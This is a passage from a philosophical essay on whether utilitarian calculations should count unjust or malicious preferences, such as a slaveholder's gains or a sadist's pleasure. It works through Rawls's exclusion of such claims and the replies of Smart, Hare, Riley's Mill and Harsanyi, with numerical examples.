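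The 1958 argument dealt only with claims, and a man who enjoys other people's lack of liberty may not be claiming anything. In 1971 Rawls called such pleasure "wrong in itself", which sounds like Moore on cruelty, but Rawls's reason was that the pleasure requires somebody to violate a fair principle. A man who enjoys a novel about galley slaves doesn't need anyone to violate one. If his pleasure is also wrong, it must be for a reason Rawls did not supply.

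### The disgusted majority

Later in the book, Rawls imagined a majority who regard certain religious or sexual practices as an abomination. It is not enough for them that the practices stay out of sight, because the mere thought that they are going on arouses anger and hatred. Suppose that 950 people feel this way about a rite practised by 50 others. A ban would relieve each member of the majority by 1 and cost each member of the minority 15. The total changes by

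950 × 1 − 50 × 15 = +200

A utilitarian who wants to protect the minority has to show that other considerations, such as the fear a ban would cause among other minorities, reverse the result. Rawls said that such an argument may or may not succeed. His theory doesn't need it, because the majority's disgust has no weight unless it has some basis in fair principles. That leaves only the minority's loss of 750 in the calculation, but the ban is unjust because it denies the minority an equal liberty, not because of that loss.

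Now suppose the rite involves ringing bells at four in the morning. The majority loses sleep, which is an injury, and people can complain of injuries under principles they would all acknowledge. So the lost sleep counts, and the minority may have to ring its bells later in the day. The people who were angry about the rite itself may be just as angry about the bells, but only their anger about the bells supports a claim they could fairly press on others.

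Rawls accepted that a government may be unable to protect liberty against a passionate majority and may have to give way. But he denied that the strength of the majority's feelings justifies the result.

Rawls also stated his conclusion more carefully here. He held that satisfying the majority's feelings has no value that can be "put in the scales against the claims of ..." This is narrower than saying that it has no value at all, and the argument supports it better, as in the case of the boy and his sister's cake. Rawls did not need the broader claim, because in his theory nobody chooses institutions by adding up satisfactions. He wrote that if just institutions happened to produce the greatest total satisfaction, it would be a coincidence.

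### What the veil of ignorance changed

In the general position Rawls described in 1958, a planter knew that he wanted to keep his plantation, and only his commitment to principles in advance restrained him. By 1971 Rawls had replaced this with the original position, in which a "veil of ignorance" keeps the parties from knowing their places in society, their talents and their particular aims, so the planter no longer knows whether he has a plantation or would enjoy owning one.

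This gives Rawls a different reason to exclude unjust preferences. In 1958 he had argued from who could complain if others granted or denied a claim. In *A Theory of Justice*, people choose principles of justice behind the veil of ignorance, including a principle of equal liberty, and implicitly agree to keep their later aims within those principles. Someone who discovers a taste for domination when the veil lifts has therefore already agreed not to press it. The exclusion follows from the priority of the principles, without a separate argument about complaints.

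In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls kept the idea that participants should be able to justify their practices to one another. When institutions satisfy his principles of justice, he wrote, participants can tell each other that they are cooperating on terms they would have agreed to as free and equal persons. A slaveholder cannot justify slavery to a slave in this way.

But exclusion now depends entirely on which principles the parties choose. Early in the book, Rawls concedes that, for all he has shown so far, they might choose some form of the principle of utility. The contract would then be a roundabout way of justifying utilitarianism. (The economist John Harsanyi had already used a similar veil in the 1950s to argue for that view.) Parties who chose utility would have agreed to count everybody's satisfactions, including the slaveholder's. Rawls therefore also has to show that people ignorant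 of their place would insist on equal liberty, because their ignorance does not exclude anything by itself.

### Is the argument circular?

The parties choose principles to protect their interests, and those principles then determine which interests count. A critic can object that this is circular. If the parties consider the slaveholder's interest in owning people, an unjust interest helps shape the principles that are supposed to rule it out. If they exclude that interest, they must already know it is unjust, so they don't need the principles to establish that.

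Rawls can answer that the parties reason only about what he called primary goods, not about particular interests. Primary goods are things people want whatever else they want, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. He explained why anyone would want them with a "thin" theory of the good, which consists of little more than ordinary standards of rational choice. People may disagree about finer points of rationality, such as how to deal with uncertainty, but he thought this would not affect which principles the parties adopt. Those principles then restrict people's actual aims. One needs a full account of what is good for a particular person only after that, which is also when the slaveholder's desire first comes up.

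Matthew and Luke could do something similar. Before either takes up an instrument, each can see that he will probably want some evenings for playing and some for quiet, and they can divide the week on that basis. If Matthew later finds that he enjoys spoiling Luke's sonatas, that enjoyment will not have influenced the rule, and no one will have had to judge it wrong in advance to exclude it.

This answers the charge as stated, but the answer depends heavily on what the list of primary goods includes. Control over other people's labour would help with almost any plan of life, so one might ask why it is not on the list. A party behind the veil could well want it, but he could not secure it for everyone, because every master needs somebody to serve him. He would be accepting a chance of servitude along with the chance of mastery. Whether he should take that gamble is the question about caution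 that Rawls left open in 1958.

Rawls admitted a different weakness in the preface to the revised edition. He had originally left it unclear whether what counts as a primary good depends only on facts about human psychology or also on a moral ideal of the person. He decided that it also depends on the moral ideal. Primary goods, in his revised account, are what people need as free and equal citizens who can develop a sense of justice and pursue a conception of the good, whether or not they prefer them.

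This means that liberty would still be a primary good even if psychologists discovered that most people crave power over others more. But it also means that the argument starts from a moral idea, that persons are free and equal. The argument isn't circular, because that idea includes nothing about slaveholding or which desires are unjust. But starting there limits whom the argument can persuade. Bentham would say that Rawls has excluded the slaveholder's satisfaction by appealing to an ideal that a utilitarian has no reason to put before happiness.

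Rawls would have accepted that he started from moral convictions. He held that the original position should yield principles that match people's considered judgments about justice, after they have adjusted the principles and the judgments to each other. *Rawls's Theory of Justice*, a dissertation chapter, raises the question of why anyone should use an imaginary contract if ordinary judgments are the test. One reason is that the contract can extend judgments people are sure of to cases where they are unsure. Nearly everyone is sure about slavery and fewer people are sure about the disgusted majority, but the contract shows that the two cases have the same structure.

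### Excluding a claim and excluding a person

Rawls held that a man who enjoys other people's lack of liberty has no claim to this enjoyment, but he did not deny him other claims. Slaveholders are members of society, and Rawls held that every member has an inviolability founded on justice that even the welfare of everyone else cannot override.

Suppose that abolition ruins a slaveholder. He asks the state to compensate him for the labour he has lost, and he also asks for bread. His request for compensation counts for nothing because it repeats his old claim that he was entitled to the labour. His request for bread counts in full because any hungry person could make it, and he would have to acknowledge it from his former slaves. A doctor who has one dose of medicine and two patients with the same fever, one of them a former slaveholder, has no reason here to prefer the other patient.

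A test of claims is therefore less severe than Kant's condition of a good will, and it doesn't require assessing anyone's character. It also gives no support to enslaving the masters in turn. They have the same claims to liberty as everyone else, and their past conduct does not make a new form of slavery acceptable.

A society that does not apply the concept of justice to its slaves is excluding persons. Their interests may still matter to somebody, as the health of livestock matters to a farmer, but the slaves have no standing to make any claim. Critics have argued that Rawls's theory risks excluding people who cannot reciprocate in the same way.

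### Those who cannot reciprocate

The worry comes from Rawls's assumption that people have similar abilities and can gain by cooperating. Moura and Cipriani report that Brian Barry and Martha Nussbaum took this to mean that people accept rules of justice only to get others to follow them too. A person with a severe disability who cannot contribute might then have no claims of justice at all. Allen Buchanan called this kind of view self-interested reciprocity and contrasted it with one that bases justice on what a person is.

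If the critics were right, excluding unjust gains would fail where it is most needed. Suppose attendants in a residential home sell the patients' food and keep the money. If the patients are outside justice, the attendants violate no fair principle, so their gain is not unjust and counts in the sum like any other.

Lister (2011), in *Justice as Fairness and Reciprocity*, replies that distributive justice still covers people who are unable to contribute, because their failure to contribute shows no lack of recognition for others. On his account, duties to share fairly depend on reasonable assurance that people who can reciprocate will do so. Some duties do not depend even on this assurance. In an example that Moura and Cipriani quote from him, the fact that a known murderer would kill you if he could does not give you the right to kill him for some unrelated benefit when he has no chance to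 attack. Moura and Cipriani add that Lister's account leaves open exactly how much society owes to people with disabilities.

The test of claims requires less than this, because only the attendants have to be able to reason about principles. The test is whether they would acknowledge the practice if they were the patients, and they plainly would not. The same goes for someone who steals from an infant. Rawls's theory also protects infants in a second way, since he held that the capacity for a sense of justice is enough for equal justice even before it has developed.

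This answer does not extend easily to animals. Rawls acknowledged, in a passage that *Rawls's Theory of Justice* quotes, that his theory seemed "to leave out of account how we are to conduct" ourselves toward them. He thought cruelty to animals was wrong, but not as a matter of justice. One could ask Cen to imagine being the cat, as one asks the attendants to imagine being the patients, but the patients are persons with claims, and the 1958 argument had not shown that a cat could have claims. If the ability to suffer is enough to bring a creature under the test, then the test relies mostly on sympathy and little on reciprocity. If it is not enough, the test does not exclude Cen's pleasure, and one needs some other reason not to count it.

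### Reciprocity or bargaining

Barry also thought that Rawls wavered between justice as impartial concern for everybody's good and justice as mutual advantage, in which people accept rules because each of them gains. Allan Gibbard replied that Rawls had a third idea of justice, which Gibbard called fair reciprocity, and Rawls agreed. *Advantage, mutual vs. reciprocal* (2024) says that Rawls placed reciprocity between impartiality and mutual advantage.

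Mutual advantage and fair reciprocity both require that everyone gain, but they measure the gain from different starting points. Suppose that people in the earlier society of 90 slaveholders and 10 slaves can transfer what they gain and lose. The holders lose 180 in total from abolition. If each slave loses 20 under slavery, abolition is worth 200 to the slaves, and they can buy their freedom by paying a little over 18 each. Everyone, including the holders, is then better off than under slavery, which is roughly the kind of bargain Bentham recommended. If each slave loses only 15, freedom is worth 150 to the slaves in total, so they cannot pay what the holders want and they stay enslaved.

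Someone who cares only about mutual advantage has no objection to either outcome. In the first, people give up nearly everything they gain in exchange for a liberty that others had no right to withhold. In the second, a slight improvement in their treatment has removed their chance to bargain for it.

Lister, whom Komter quotes on this point, instead describes Rawls's view as a commitment to "mutual benefit from a fair baseline", by which he means an equal division of primary goods. Compared with that baseline, slavery makes ten people worse off, so it is ruled out in both cases. The slaveholders cannot claim that abolition is a loss for which someone must compensate them, because the fair baseline never included the slaves' labour.

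Rawls's assumption that nobody is strong enough to dominate the others describes only the position from which people judge a practice. It still leaves the suspicion that his principles are a bargain, which the strong would keep only until they no longer needed to. But a powerful person who drops the principles as soon as they stop being useful never had the commitment Rawls was describing. Many people may well behave like that, which makes just institutions less stable without making the abandoned principles less fair.

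A more serious problem is that one needs some idea of justice to say which baseline is fair. Lister concedes something close to this when he argues that distributive justice cannot come from a duty to return benefits, since one must already have a conception of justice to know what counts as a benefit and what return is due. His 2024 book treats reciprocity as a condition that limits other duties, according to New Books Network's *Andrew Lister, "Justice and Reciprocity" (Oxford UP, 2024)*. Those duties must then come from elsewhere, presumably from the equal standing of persons.

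Samuel Freeman, as Moura and Cipriani report, separated reciprocity in the exchange of advantages from reciprocity in justification, which means that citizens can accept the reasons for their shared principles. Lister's concession damages any theory that derives justice from the exchange of advantages. The test of which claims count relies on reciprocity in justification, so it still holds, but only for those who already accept that they owe one another a justification.

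### When people disagree about what is fair

People in most actual societies do not share one set of principles. Rawls granted in a passage included in *A Theory of Justice Excerpts* (2015) that "what is just and unjust is usually in dispute", though he thought people on each side still have a conception of justice. Two people with different conceptions may each exclude a satisfaction that the other counts.

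This matters more for some claims than for others. In the preface to the revised edition, Rawls said he would now separate the argument for equal basic liberties from the argument for his difference principle, which permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. He thought the case for the liberties was much stronger. He compared his theory with a "mixed conception" that keeps the equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity but replaces the difference principle with average utility.

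An heir might oppose a tax on large inheritances. His untaxed income would raise average utility slightly but do nothing for the worst off. Under the difference principle his claim is unjust and counts for nothing, but under the mixed conception it counts if his fortune does not damage anyone's liberty or fair opportunity. The slaveholder's claim fails under both, so one can be confident about excluding his income without having settled whether to exclude the heir's.

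Requiring principles that everyone actually accepts would not work, because a sincere slaveholder could then veto equal liberty. Lister (2017), in *Public Reason and Reciprocity*, considers a related difficulty about the reasons citizens may give one another for laws. He suggests that a justification needs to be acceptable only from points of view that include the requirement of mutual justification. This would deny a veto to anyone who refuses to justify himself to slaves. It would not settle the dispute over inheritance, because both sides may be willing to justify themselves.

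Rawls excludes claims known to be unjust, but he gives no rule for a legislator who thinks that the heir's claim is only probably unfair. If she leaves out the heir's gain, she may ignore a legitimate interest. She could instead discount it to reflect her doubts, but a large enough fortune would overcome the discount, which is what exclusion was meant to prevent.

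## 1973–1988: utilitarians who go on counting every preference

In the 1970s, J. J. C. Smart and R. M. Hare both held that utilitarians should count every preference, including unjust ones. Each thought it is good for people to feel that cruel or unjust satisfactions shouldn't count, but that this feeling is a poor guide to what those satisfactions are worth. A utilitarian who is told to leave out a slaveholder's gain can ask who decided that it was unjust, and how. If the answer appeals to what decent people feel about slavery, he may think that counting every gain and loss is a better method.

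### A sadist alone in the universe

In *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), the Australian philosopher Smart defended utilitarianism and Williams argued against it in separate essays. Smart imagined a universe whose only conscious being falsely believes that others exist in exquisite torment, and is delighted by the thought. He preferred this universe to an empty one, and to one whose only inhabitant has the same false belief but grieves over it. He did so because the sadist is happy and has nobody to harm.

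Moore had drawn the opposite conclusion about imaginary victims, and Smart admitted that it is hard not to feel some repugnance. He compared the feeling to a conditioned dislike of food. A child who got an electric shock whenever he tasted cheese would come to find cheese itself disgusting. Similarly, Smart argued, sadism disgusts people because real sadists always do harm. If the laws of psychology made every sadist's schemes backfire and do a great deal of good, people would feel better disposed towards sadists.

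The cheese story explains why people would dislike sadism even if it were harmless in itself. It doesn't show that sadism is harmless, since the cheese a child has been trained to avoid may also have gone off. A similar story would cast doubt on Smart's own starting point, because people might have learned to approve of pleasure from its usual association with things that keep them alive and well. Smart did not claim to have a proof. He thought that ultimate moral principles express attitudes, and he had little interest in arguing with anyone who disagreed about the sadist, because every actual sadist gives people ample reason to abhor him.

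Smart's example has no victim and no consequences, which leaves only our reaction to the sadist's state of mind. Rawls's argument doesn't apply, because the sadist makes no claim on anyone. One can therefore agree with Smart about the sadist and with Rawls about the slaveholder.

The sadist wants other people to suffer, but nobody is suffering, so he gets pleasure without having his preference satisfied. The example is therefore about whether cruel pleasures count, and has little bearing on unjust preferences. To extend his conclusion from the sadist to the slaveholder, Smart must also assume that a pleasure keeps the value it has in isolation when there is a victim. Moore's principle of organic unities contradicts this assumption. Smart complained that the principle would let Moore reproduce any of Ross's verdicts, and so destroys what is utilitarian in Moore's theory. That may be true,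 but it gives no reason to think that a pleasure keeps its value when there is a victim.

Smart also discussed Rawls's view of fairness. He asked why, if it is rational for a man to accept the pain of a visit to the dentist to avoid toothache, it is not rational to choose a similar pain for Jones to save Robinson from toothache. Rawls had objected in 1971 that Jones and Robinson are different people. Smart conceded that his question was only rhetorical, and that someone could consistently treat fairness as an ultimate principle. He himself would keep fairness as an "important, but not inviolable, rule of thumb."

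### Hare's argument from everyone's place

Hare thought he could derive the utilitarian sum from the meaning of moral words, without appealing to moral feeling. He set this out in a 1976 essay, which Sen and Williams reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982).

According to Hare, a person who says that something ought to be done prescribes it for every situation exactly like this one, whichever position he occupies. A planter who says that slavery ought to continue therefore prescribes it for the case in which he is the slave. Since he might occupy any of the positions, he has to give equal weight to everyone's equal interests. To explain this, Hare borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher C. I. Lewis in which you live the lives of all the people affected, one after another in random order, with each person's desires instead of your own. In each life you would want its desires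 satisfied, so over the whole series you would want the greatest total satisfaction, which is what utilitarians seek.

Hare corrected people's desires only by counting what they would want if they were fully informed and clear-headed about their own interests. This removes a man's desire to drink poison he has mistaken for wine, but it leaves a slaveholder's desire for his income, since the slaveholder may be very well informed about it.

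Hare thought his procedure had nearly the same form as Rawls's, and that Rawls avoided utilitarianism "only by a very liberal use of intuitions". But Rawls asks which claims people could acknowledge to one another, whereas Hare has each person take on everyone's actual wants, including the slaveholder's, at full strength.

Hare moves from what someone would want in another person's place to what he should now prescribe for that place, and this step is doubtful. Suppose a man stands to inherit a plantation and knows that owning it would give him a taste for it. He can foresee that he would want to keep the slaves, yet he now wants somebody to stop him if that happens. Hare's method requires him to set aside his present desires while making his moral judgement, and this wish is set aside with them because Hare classes ideals as desires. The heir's objection to slavery then counts only as one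 affected party's desire, at whatever strength he feels it. This is impartial if moral objections are desires of that sort, which Rawls denied.

Hare welcomed the result because it let him deal with the problem of the fanatic, which had troubled him since the 1960s. A fanatic is so attached to an ideal that he would accept it even if he were its victim, like a Nazi who sincerely says that he should be killed if he turns out to be Jewish. Once ideals count as desires, the Nazi's ideal gets only its due weight, whoever holds it.

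The method still gives some weight to the Nazi's desire to have no Jews around. Hare said this desire ought to be satisfied if it were strong enough to outweigh all the suffering needed to satisfy it. But he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had such an intense desire, and that nobody is likely to meet a fanatic "of this heroic stature".

Many mild preferences can add up to a large total. Suppose 1,000 people each have a preference of strength 100 against being expelled from a country. A single fanatic's desire to expel them would need a strength of more than 100,000 to outweigh theirs, which is hard to imagine. But if two million people each mildly wanted them gone, a strength of just over 0.05 each would be enough. Hare could answer that an expulsion spreads fear and hatred well beyond its victims, and he would usually be right. This differs from his answer about heroic fanatics, though,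 and it depends on what the side effects actually are.

### Two levels of moral thinking

Most people would say that the Nazi's wish should count for nothing, however strong it is. Hare explained this conviction, and why it is no objection to his theory, by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. (In *Moral Thinking*, published in 1981, he called them intuitive and critical.)

At the first level, people apply general principles that they learned when young, often quickly and under stress. At the second, a person with plenty of time and complete information works out what would be best in a particular case. Hare imagined an archangel who could do this perfectly and had ordinary children to bring up. The archangel would implant principles that the children could not break without the greatest repugnance. Hare insisted that these are more than rules of thumb, which people break without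 compunction. The archangel wouldn't teach the children to calculate on every occasion, because they would lack the time and the facts and would deceive themselves in their own favour.

The archangel would choose the principles whose general acceptance brought people's conduct closest to what he would recommend. When comparing principles, he would weight each case by how likely it is to occur, so fantastic cases would hardly matter. He would also teach his children to think at the second level as far as they could, for when their principles conflict, when a case is very unusual, and when they choose principles for the next generation.

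Hare applied this to the sadist with a real victim. The victim's suffering is normally greater than the sadist's pleasure, the sadist can often find a substitute or even a cure, and letting him have his way has enormous side effects. The archangel might therefore teach his children that a sadist's pleasure is no reason at all for allowing cruelty. They would grow up agreeing with Rawls about such cases, though the archangel would still count the pleasure.

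So for Hare, people's revulsion at an invented case in which cruelty has the best outcome proves nothing. A driver who has learned to brake when a child runs into the road will also brake for a cardboard cut-out of a child, and it is good that he does. Similarly, on Hare's account, a well-brought-up person who refuses to be cruel in such a case might be acting wrongly, but the refusal would still show good character.

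This is a strong reply to anyone whose whole argument is that the utilitarian conclusion feels monstrous. But invented cases can also test explanations of why slavery is wrong. One theory is that it is wrong because of its effect on the total satisfaction of preferences, and another is that it is wrong because nobody could justify it to the slaves. In real life the two theories nearly always give the same verdict, so one has to change the numbers to see which of them explains it. Hare himself allowed fantastic cases in second-level thinking. Explaining how people come by their feelings also doesn't answer Rawls's argument from complaints.

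Sen and Williams also asked where in a society theories of this type locate the utilitarian justification. If officials think like archangels and citizens do not, the officials may be weighing gains that they have taught everyone else to ignore. Hare answered that one person can do both kinds of thinking at different times. That person would then have to treat slavery as beyond discussion most of the time but, in calm reflection, as a question about total preference satisfaction.

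### Juba and Camaica

Hare applied the theory to slavery in "What Is Wrong with Slavery" (1979). *The Ps, the Qs, and the War*, in *Liberties*, quotes the opening, where he says he can call slavery wrong with more feeling than most people, "having in a manner of speaking been a slave." As a prisoner of the Japanese in the Second World War, he had worked on the Burma railway.

He set out to answer the objection, quoted in Felicifia's *Slavery and Utilitarianism*, that utilitarianism could sometimes "condone or even commend slavery". According to Felicifia, he argued that the conviction that slavery is wrong is both true and the best one for people to have.

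Hare imagined two neighbouring islands. On Juba, a benevolent elite manages long-established slave plantations for the good of all and uses no cruel or unusual punishments. The people of Camaica are free but very poor, and they regularly ask to become slaves on Juba. Hare accepted that it would be right not to abolish slavery on Juba, but he denied that any such place is likely to exist. He argued that, given human nature, masters would not treat their slaves humanely, and owning people would gradually corrupt their moral sense until any advantages of the system had gone. On his view, slavery is wrong because in practice it generally increases misery, not because it violates a fundamental right.

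Juba is an odd test of whether unjust preferences count, because the slaves' own welfare favours it, and Rawls never proposed to exclude that. If each slave on Juba has a welfare of 6 and each free person on Camaica has 4, Juba does better even without counting the elite's satisfactions. The case is harder if the slaves lose 150 and the holders gain 180, since slavery then produces more total welfare only because the holders' gains count, and nobody would move there to be a slave.

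Juba is more awkward for Rawls than that case, however. He allowed inequalities that work to everyone's advantage, and a slave on Juba might say that slavery there does. Rawls could answer that Juba should be compared with Juba under free labour, not with Camaica, and that the slaves must be able to reach the better positions. If free labour would ruin Juba too, he has to rely on the priority of equal liberty. Steinhoff, in *Unsavoury Implications of A Theory of Justice and The Law of Peoples*, charges that Rawls's premises, followed to their logical conclusions, would justify slavery. The priority of equal liberty is meant to prevent this, so Rawls's defence depends largely on whether people in the original position would choose that priority whatever the facts were.

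### Does it matter if slavery is wrong only because of the facts?

Rawls had expected utilitarians to call the everyday opinion of slavery a useful error, as Hare in effect did. Rawls answered that the principles of justice are "not contingent" in this way, and that the fact that just practices usually satisfy more desires does not fully explain the principles' force.

Rawls also considered an explanation he found in Mill, that this special force comes from the urgent feelings people naturally have in support of such useful principles. He thought that appealing to the urgency of a feeling stops the inquiry too early. The same criticism applies to the repugnance that Hare's archangel implants. That repugnance explains why well-brought-up people refuse to weigh the master's gain, but the explanation implies that they would weigh it if they knew what the archangel knows.

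Hare saw no harm in letting the wrongness of slavery depend on facts, provided the facts are very stable. Arsenic is poisonous only because of how human bodies work, but that makes it no less dangerous. How people treat those they own is well documented, and there is little reason to expect it to change.

Hare's argument doesn't help the slaveholders who claimed that their plantations were like Juba. Defenders of American slavery often said that slaves lived better than factory workers in the North. Hare could reply that people with a stake in the result are bad at such calculations, and that this is one reason to bring everyone up to reject slavery without calculating.

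But Hare's chosen facts are only some of those that determine the total. Customers who buy cheap cloth have no power over the slaves, so they can't be corrupted by power as masters can. The number of customers depends on trade and isn't limited by human nature. If a few slaves produced something that millions of people wanted, the total could favour slavery even if the masters were as cruel as Hare expected. He could fall back on Bentham's claim that free workers would produce more, but that economic generalisation is less secure than the one about masters.

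Counting the owners' gains also affects real decisions. In 1833 the British Parliament voted £20 million to compensate slave-owners and gave the slaves nothing. Rawls would disregard the owners' lost income. Under Hare's method, it is a reason to pay them, though he would surely have thought the money better spent elsewhere, since he accepted that a pound does less good the richer its owner is. Rosen reports that Paul Kelly similarly criticised Bentham for recognising obligations to secure the masters' property while rejecting slavery, and contrasted him with Rawls.

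A utilitarian might accept and defend this. In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell answers the charge that utilitarians treat people as mere containers for happiness. He argues that satisfaction is good because it is good for the particular person who has it, and that each person's interests have separate value. Someone with enough antidote for only one of two poisoned people should feel torn, not indifferent as they would be between a $20 bill and two tens. If this is right, the slave owner's loss is a reason against abolition for his own sake, though the slaves' much greater interests outweigh it. Many people would think that an abolitionist who felt torn on the owner's behalf had misunderstood slavery, a reaction Smart would attribute to conditioning.

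Hare has shown that a utilitarian need not recommend slavery in any society we are likely to see, or raise children who would consider it. But his argument for counting the master's gain works only if one already accepts that moral judgement consists in satisfying desires impartially. Rawls has identified a reason to leave that gain out, and a utilitarian can reject it only by denying that people owe one another a justification for the rules they share. Hare would either deny that they do or say that imagining oneself in everyone's place is justification enough.

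### Mill and the higher kind of utility

Mill may have had a way to put justice first without Hare's archangel, since he held that pleasures differ in kind as well as in amount. Smart represented this view as a product, x × y × z, where x is how pleasant an experience is and y and z are its other qualities. On this formula, an experience with no pleasure is worth nothing, but the most pleasant experience need not be the best.

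Riley (2008), in *The Interpretation of Maximizing Utilitarianism*, attributes a stronger view to Mill. On this view, one kind of utility is higher than another if any amount of it is more valuable than any amount of the other. The kind that people associate with justice is higher than any competing kind, so a code of equal rights and duties has absolute priority. The slaves' interest in being secure under such a code would therefore outweigh the slaveholders' income even if that income were a million times greater.

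This ranking gives Rawls's verdict on slavery but still counts the owner's income, which could presumably break a tie between two forms of slavery. It also needs a rule about which claims to security belong to the higher kind, because an owner can say that his security depends on keeping his property, slaves included. Equal rights rule out his claim, but using them to decide which security counts presupposes a view of what is just. Rawls's 1958 objection to building justice into utility therefore applies here.

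It is also doubtful whether Riley's Mill is adding up satisfactions. If J is the utility connected with justice and P is every other kind, an ordinary sum would be

W = kJ + P

for some fixed weight k. However large k is, a large enough P can make up for a loss of J, which is what Riley's ranking forbids. He accordingly gives up measuring amounts of satisfaction and comparing them between people. He uses only the order in which each person ranks the options, and combines the rankings by a form of majority voting, with a scoring rule to remove inconsistencies. He says that critics and defenders of utilitarianism since Sidgwick have wrongly assumed that it cannot recognise differences in kind. Hare shared the assumption, and Riley thinks it explains why he could not consistently join Harsanyi in ignoring malevolent preferences. If all satisfactions are of one kind, a utilitarian has no ground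 for dropping any of them.

Hare requires people to enter into everybody's desires, but Riley's Mill does not. Riley quotes Mill's remark that differences of opinion may lead a person to "denounce and defy" what others actually feel. Such a person can still promote those people's happiness, correctly understood. The voting depends on that qualification, because if 90 slaveholders and 10 slaves voted on slavery according to what they now want, the slaveholders would win. Riley's Mill gets the opposite result only if the slaveholders would rank equal rights above any income from slavery once they understood their own happiness. Some of them might understand it perfectly well and still prefer the income.

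## 1977–1992: theories that remove some preferences before adding up

Smart and Hare counted every satisfaction and tried to explain away the feeling that some shouldn't count. Other writers, several of them sympathetic to utilitarianism, thought the feeling was sound and proposed rules, called preference filters, for removing certain preferences before adding up the rest. These writers mostly had cruelty and prejudice in mind. It is less clear whether their filters also remove a slaveholder's preference for the income he gets from slavery, since he may want the money for ordinary reasons.

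Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen that shows what information a filter needs. In one society, the government takes money from a rich person and gives it to a poor one. In another, it lets the poor person torture the rich one, and the poor person enjoys it. If each of them is equally well off in both societies, a welfarist must rank the societies equally. Anyone who prefers redistribution to torture is using information about where the poor person's gain came from. Chang would use that information to exclude racist and malicious preferences.

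### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi arguably did more than most to justify adding up people's utilities, as utilitarians do. He was born in Budapest, escaped from a forced labour camp in 1944 after seven months, and later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on game theory (Weymark 2013, *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*). He summarised his moral theory in a 1977 essay that Sen and Williams reprinted.

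Harsanyi gave two arguments for adding up utilities. In the first, a millionaire who prefers capitalism because it has made him a millionaire is expressing a personal preference. To make a moral judgement, he has to choose between capitalism and socialism as though he had the same chance of occupying any position in either. A rational person in that situation goes by the average:

(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

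By this calculation, slavery was acceptable, at +0.3, to a self-interested person in the earlier society of 90 slaveholders and 10 slaves. Harsanyi thought Rawls started from almost the same model but went wrong by looking only at the worst position, which Harsanyi called a highly irrational way to decide.

The other argument needs no imaginary chooser. It has three premises:

1. Each person's own preferences among gambles meet the usual conditions of rational choice.
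2. So do the moral preferences of the person who is judging.
3. If at least one person prefers A to B, and nobody prefers B to A, then A is morally better.

The third is a version of the Pareto principle, by which an option that everyone prefers is better. Harsanyi proved that the moral value of any outcome must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

with every weight positive. If the judge must also treat everyone equally, the weights are the same.

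Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why the result has to be a sum. Ann and Bob both like coconuts least. Ann is fond of apples and Bob of strawberries. Compare two gambles, each decided by tossing a coin. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them a coconut each. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each of them has an even chance of the preferred fruit in both gambles, so the gambles are equally good for both of them and must be equally good morally. If two coconuts have a moral value of zero, it follows that

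value (apple, strawberry) = value (apple, coconut) + value (coconut, strawberry)

When Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's utility can make a moral difference, so the first term on the right is a fixed multiple of her utility. The second term is a fixed multiple of Bob's utility, so the two terms add up to a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities.

Sen objected that these utilities need not measure how well off anybody is, because they come from choices among gambles. Suppose the utility of a life is the square root of the well-being in it. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with nothing have about 3.2. Harsanyi's theorem therefore implies that the equal distribution is better, even though total well-being is 10 in both cases. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept the objection but add that the theorem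 still matters, because it links the right attitude to inequality with the right attitude to risk.

### Why goodwill stops at malice

Before calculating this sum, Harsanyi first replaced what people actually choose with their "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew the facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, thought this was already inconsistent, because Harsanyi had based his theory on people's choices and then discarded the rash or excited ones.

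But a sadist may be calm and well informed. Harsanyi therefore also excluded "clearly antisocial preferences", naming sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He held that utilitarians have duties to other people because of a general goodwill and human sympathy, and he argued that no amount of goodwill towards X could oblige anyone to help X hurt Y out of sheer malice. X is still a member of the moral community, though "not with his whole personality", and the hostile part of him is excluded when we decide what is good for society. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later took up this exclusion in writing about AI.

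This argument is attractive, and it starts from something a utilitarian already believes, but it is hard to say why it applies only to malice. Goodwill towards X doesn't seem to oblige anyone to help him hurt Y for money either. If goodwill never covers wishes that would harm somebody, then we should also exclude a slaveholder's wish for income and the wish for profit of a baker who ruins a rival by making better bread. If we instead balance our goodwill towards X against our goodwill towards Y, as utilitarians normally do, then we should count X's malicious wish along with his other wishes.

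Harsanyi could reply that a sympathetic person tries to share other people's aims. Such a person can share the slaveholder's aim of having an income while deploring how he gets it, but can't share the aim of hurting Y while wishing Y well, because that aim is only to hurt Y. This would explain why the filter removes preferences according to their motive, and it would also mean that the filter doesn't remove a preference for an unjust income that someone wants for ordinary reasons.

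Harsanyi's list of antisocial preferences can also exclude preferences that seem justified. Suppose a slave wants to see his master humbled because he justifiably resents him. Read literally, Harsanyi's filter removes the slave's wish but keeps the master's wish to profit from the slave's labour. Harsanyi could say that justified resentment is not clearly antisocial, but he would then need a way to tell which resentment is justified.

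In a footnote, Harsanyi discussed the German philosopher Leonard Nelson's proposal that people need to respect only the *legitimate* interests of others. Harsanyi thought that his own exclusion of antisocial preferences might be a special case of this principle, but complained that Nelson had given no clear criterion of legitimacy. He wrote that a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward for utilitarians, but left it for another occasion. Rawls's fair principles would supply a criterion, but Harsanyi would then have to know what justice requires before he could add up preferences.

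### Paying to burn other people's money

Hostile preferences exist outside philosophers' examples. The economists Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, put people in groups and let them anonymously destroy, or "burn", one another's winnings. Burners gained no money and paid between 2 and 25 pence for each pound they destroyed, depending on the session. About 62 per cent of the participants still burned some of the others' money.

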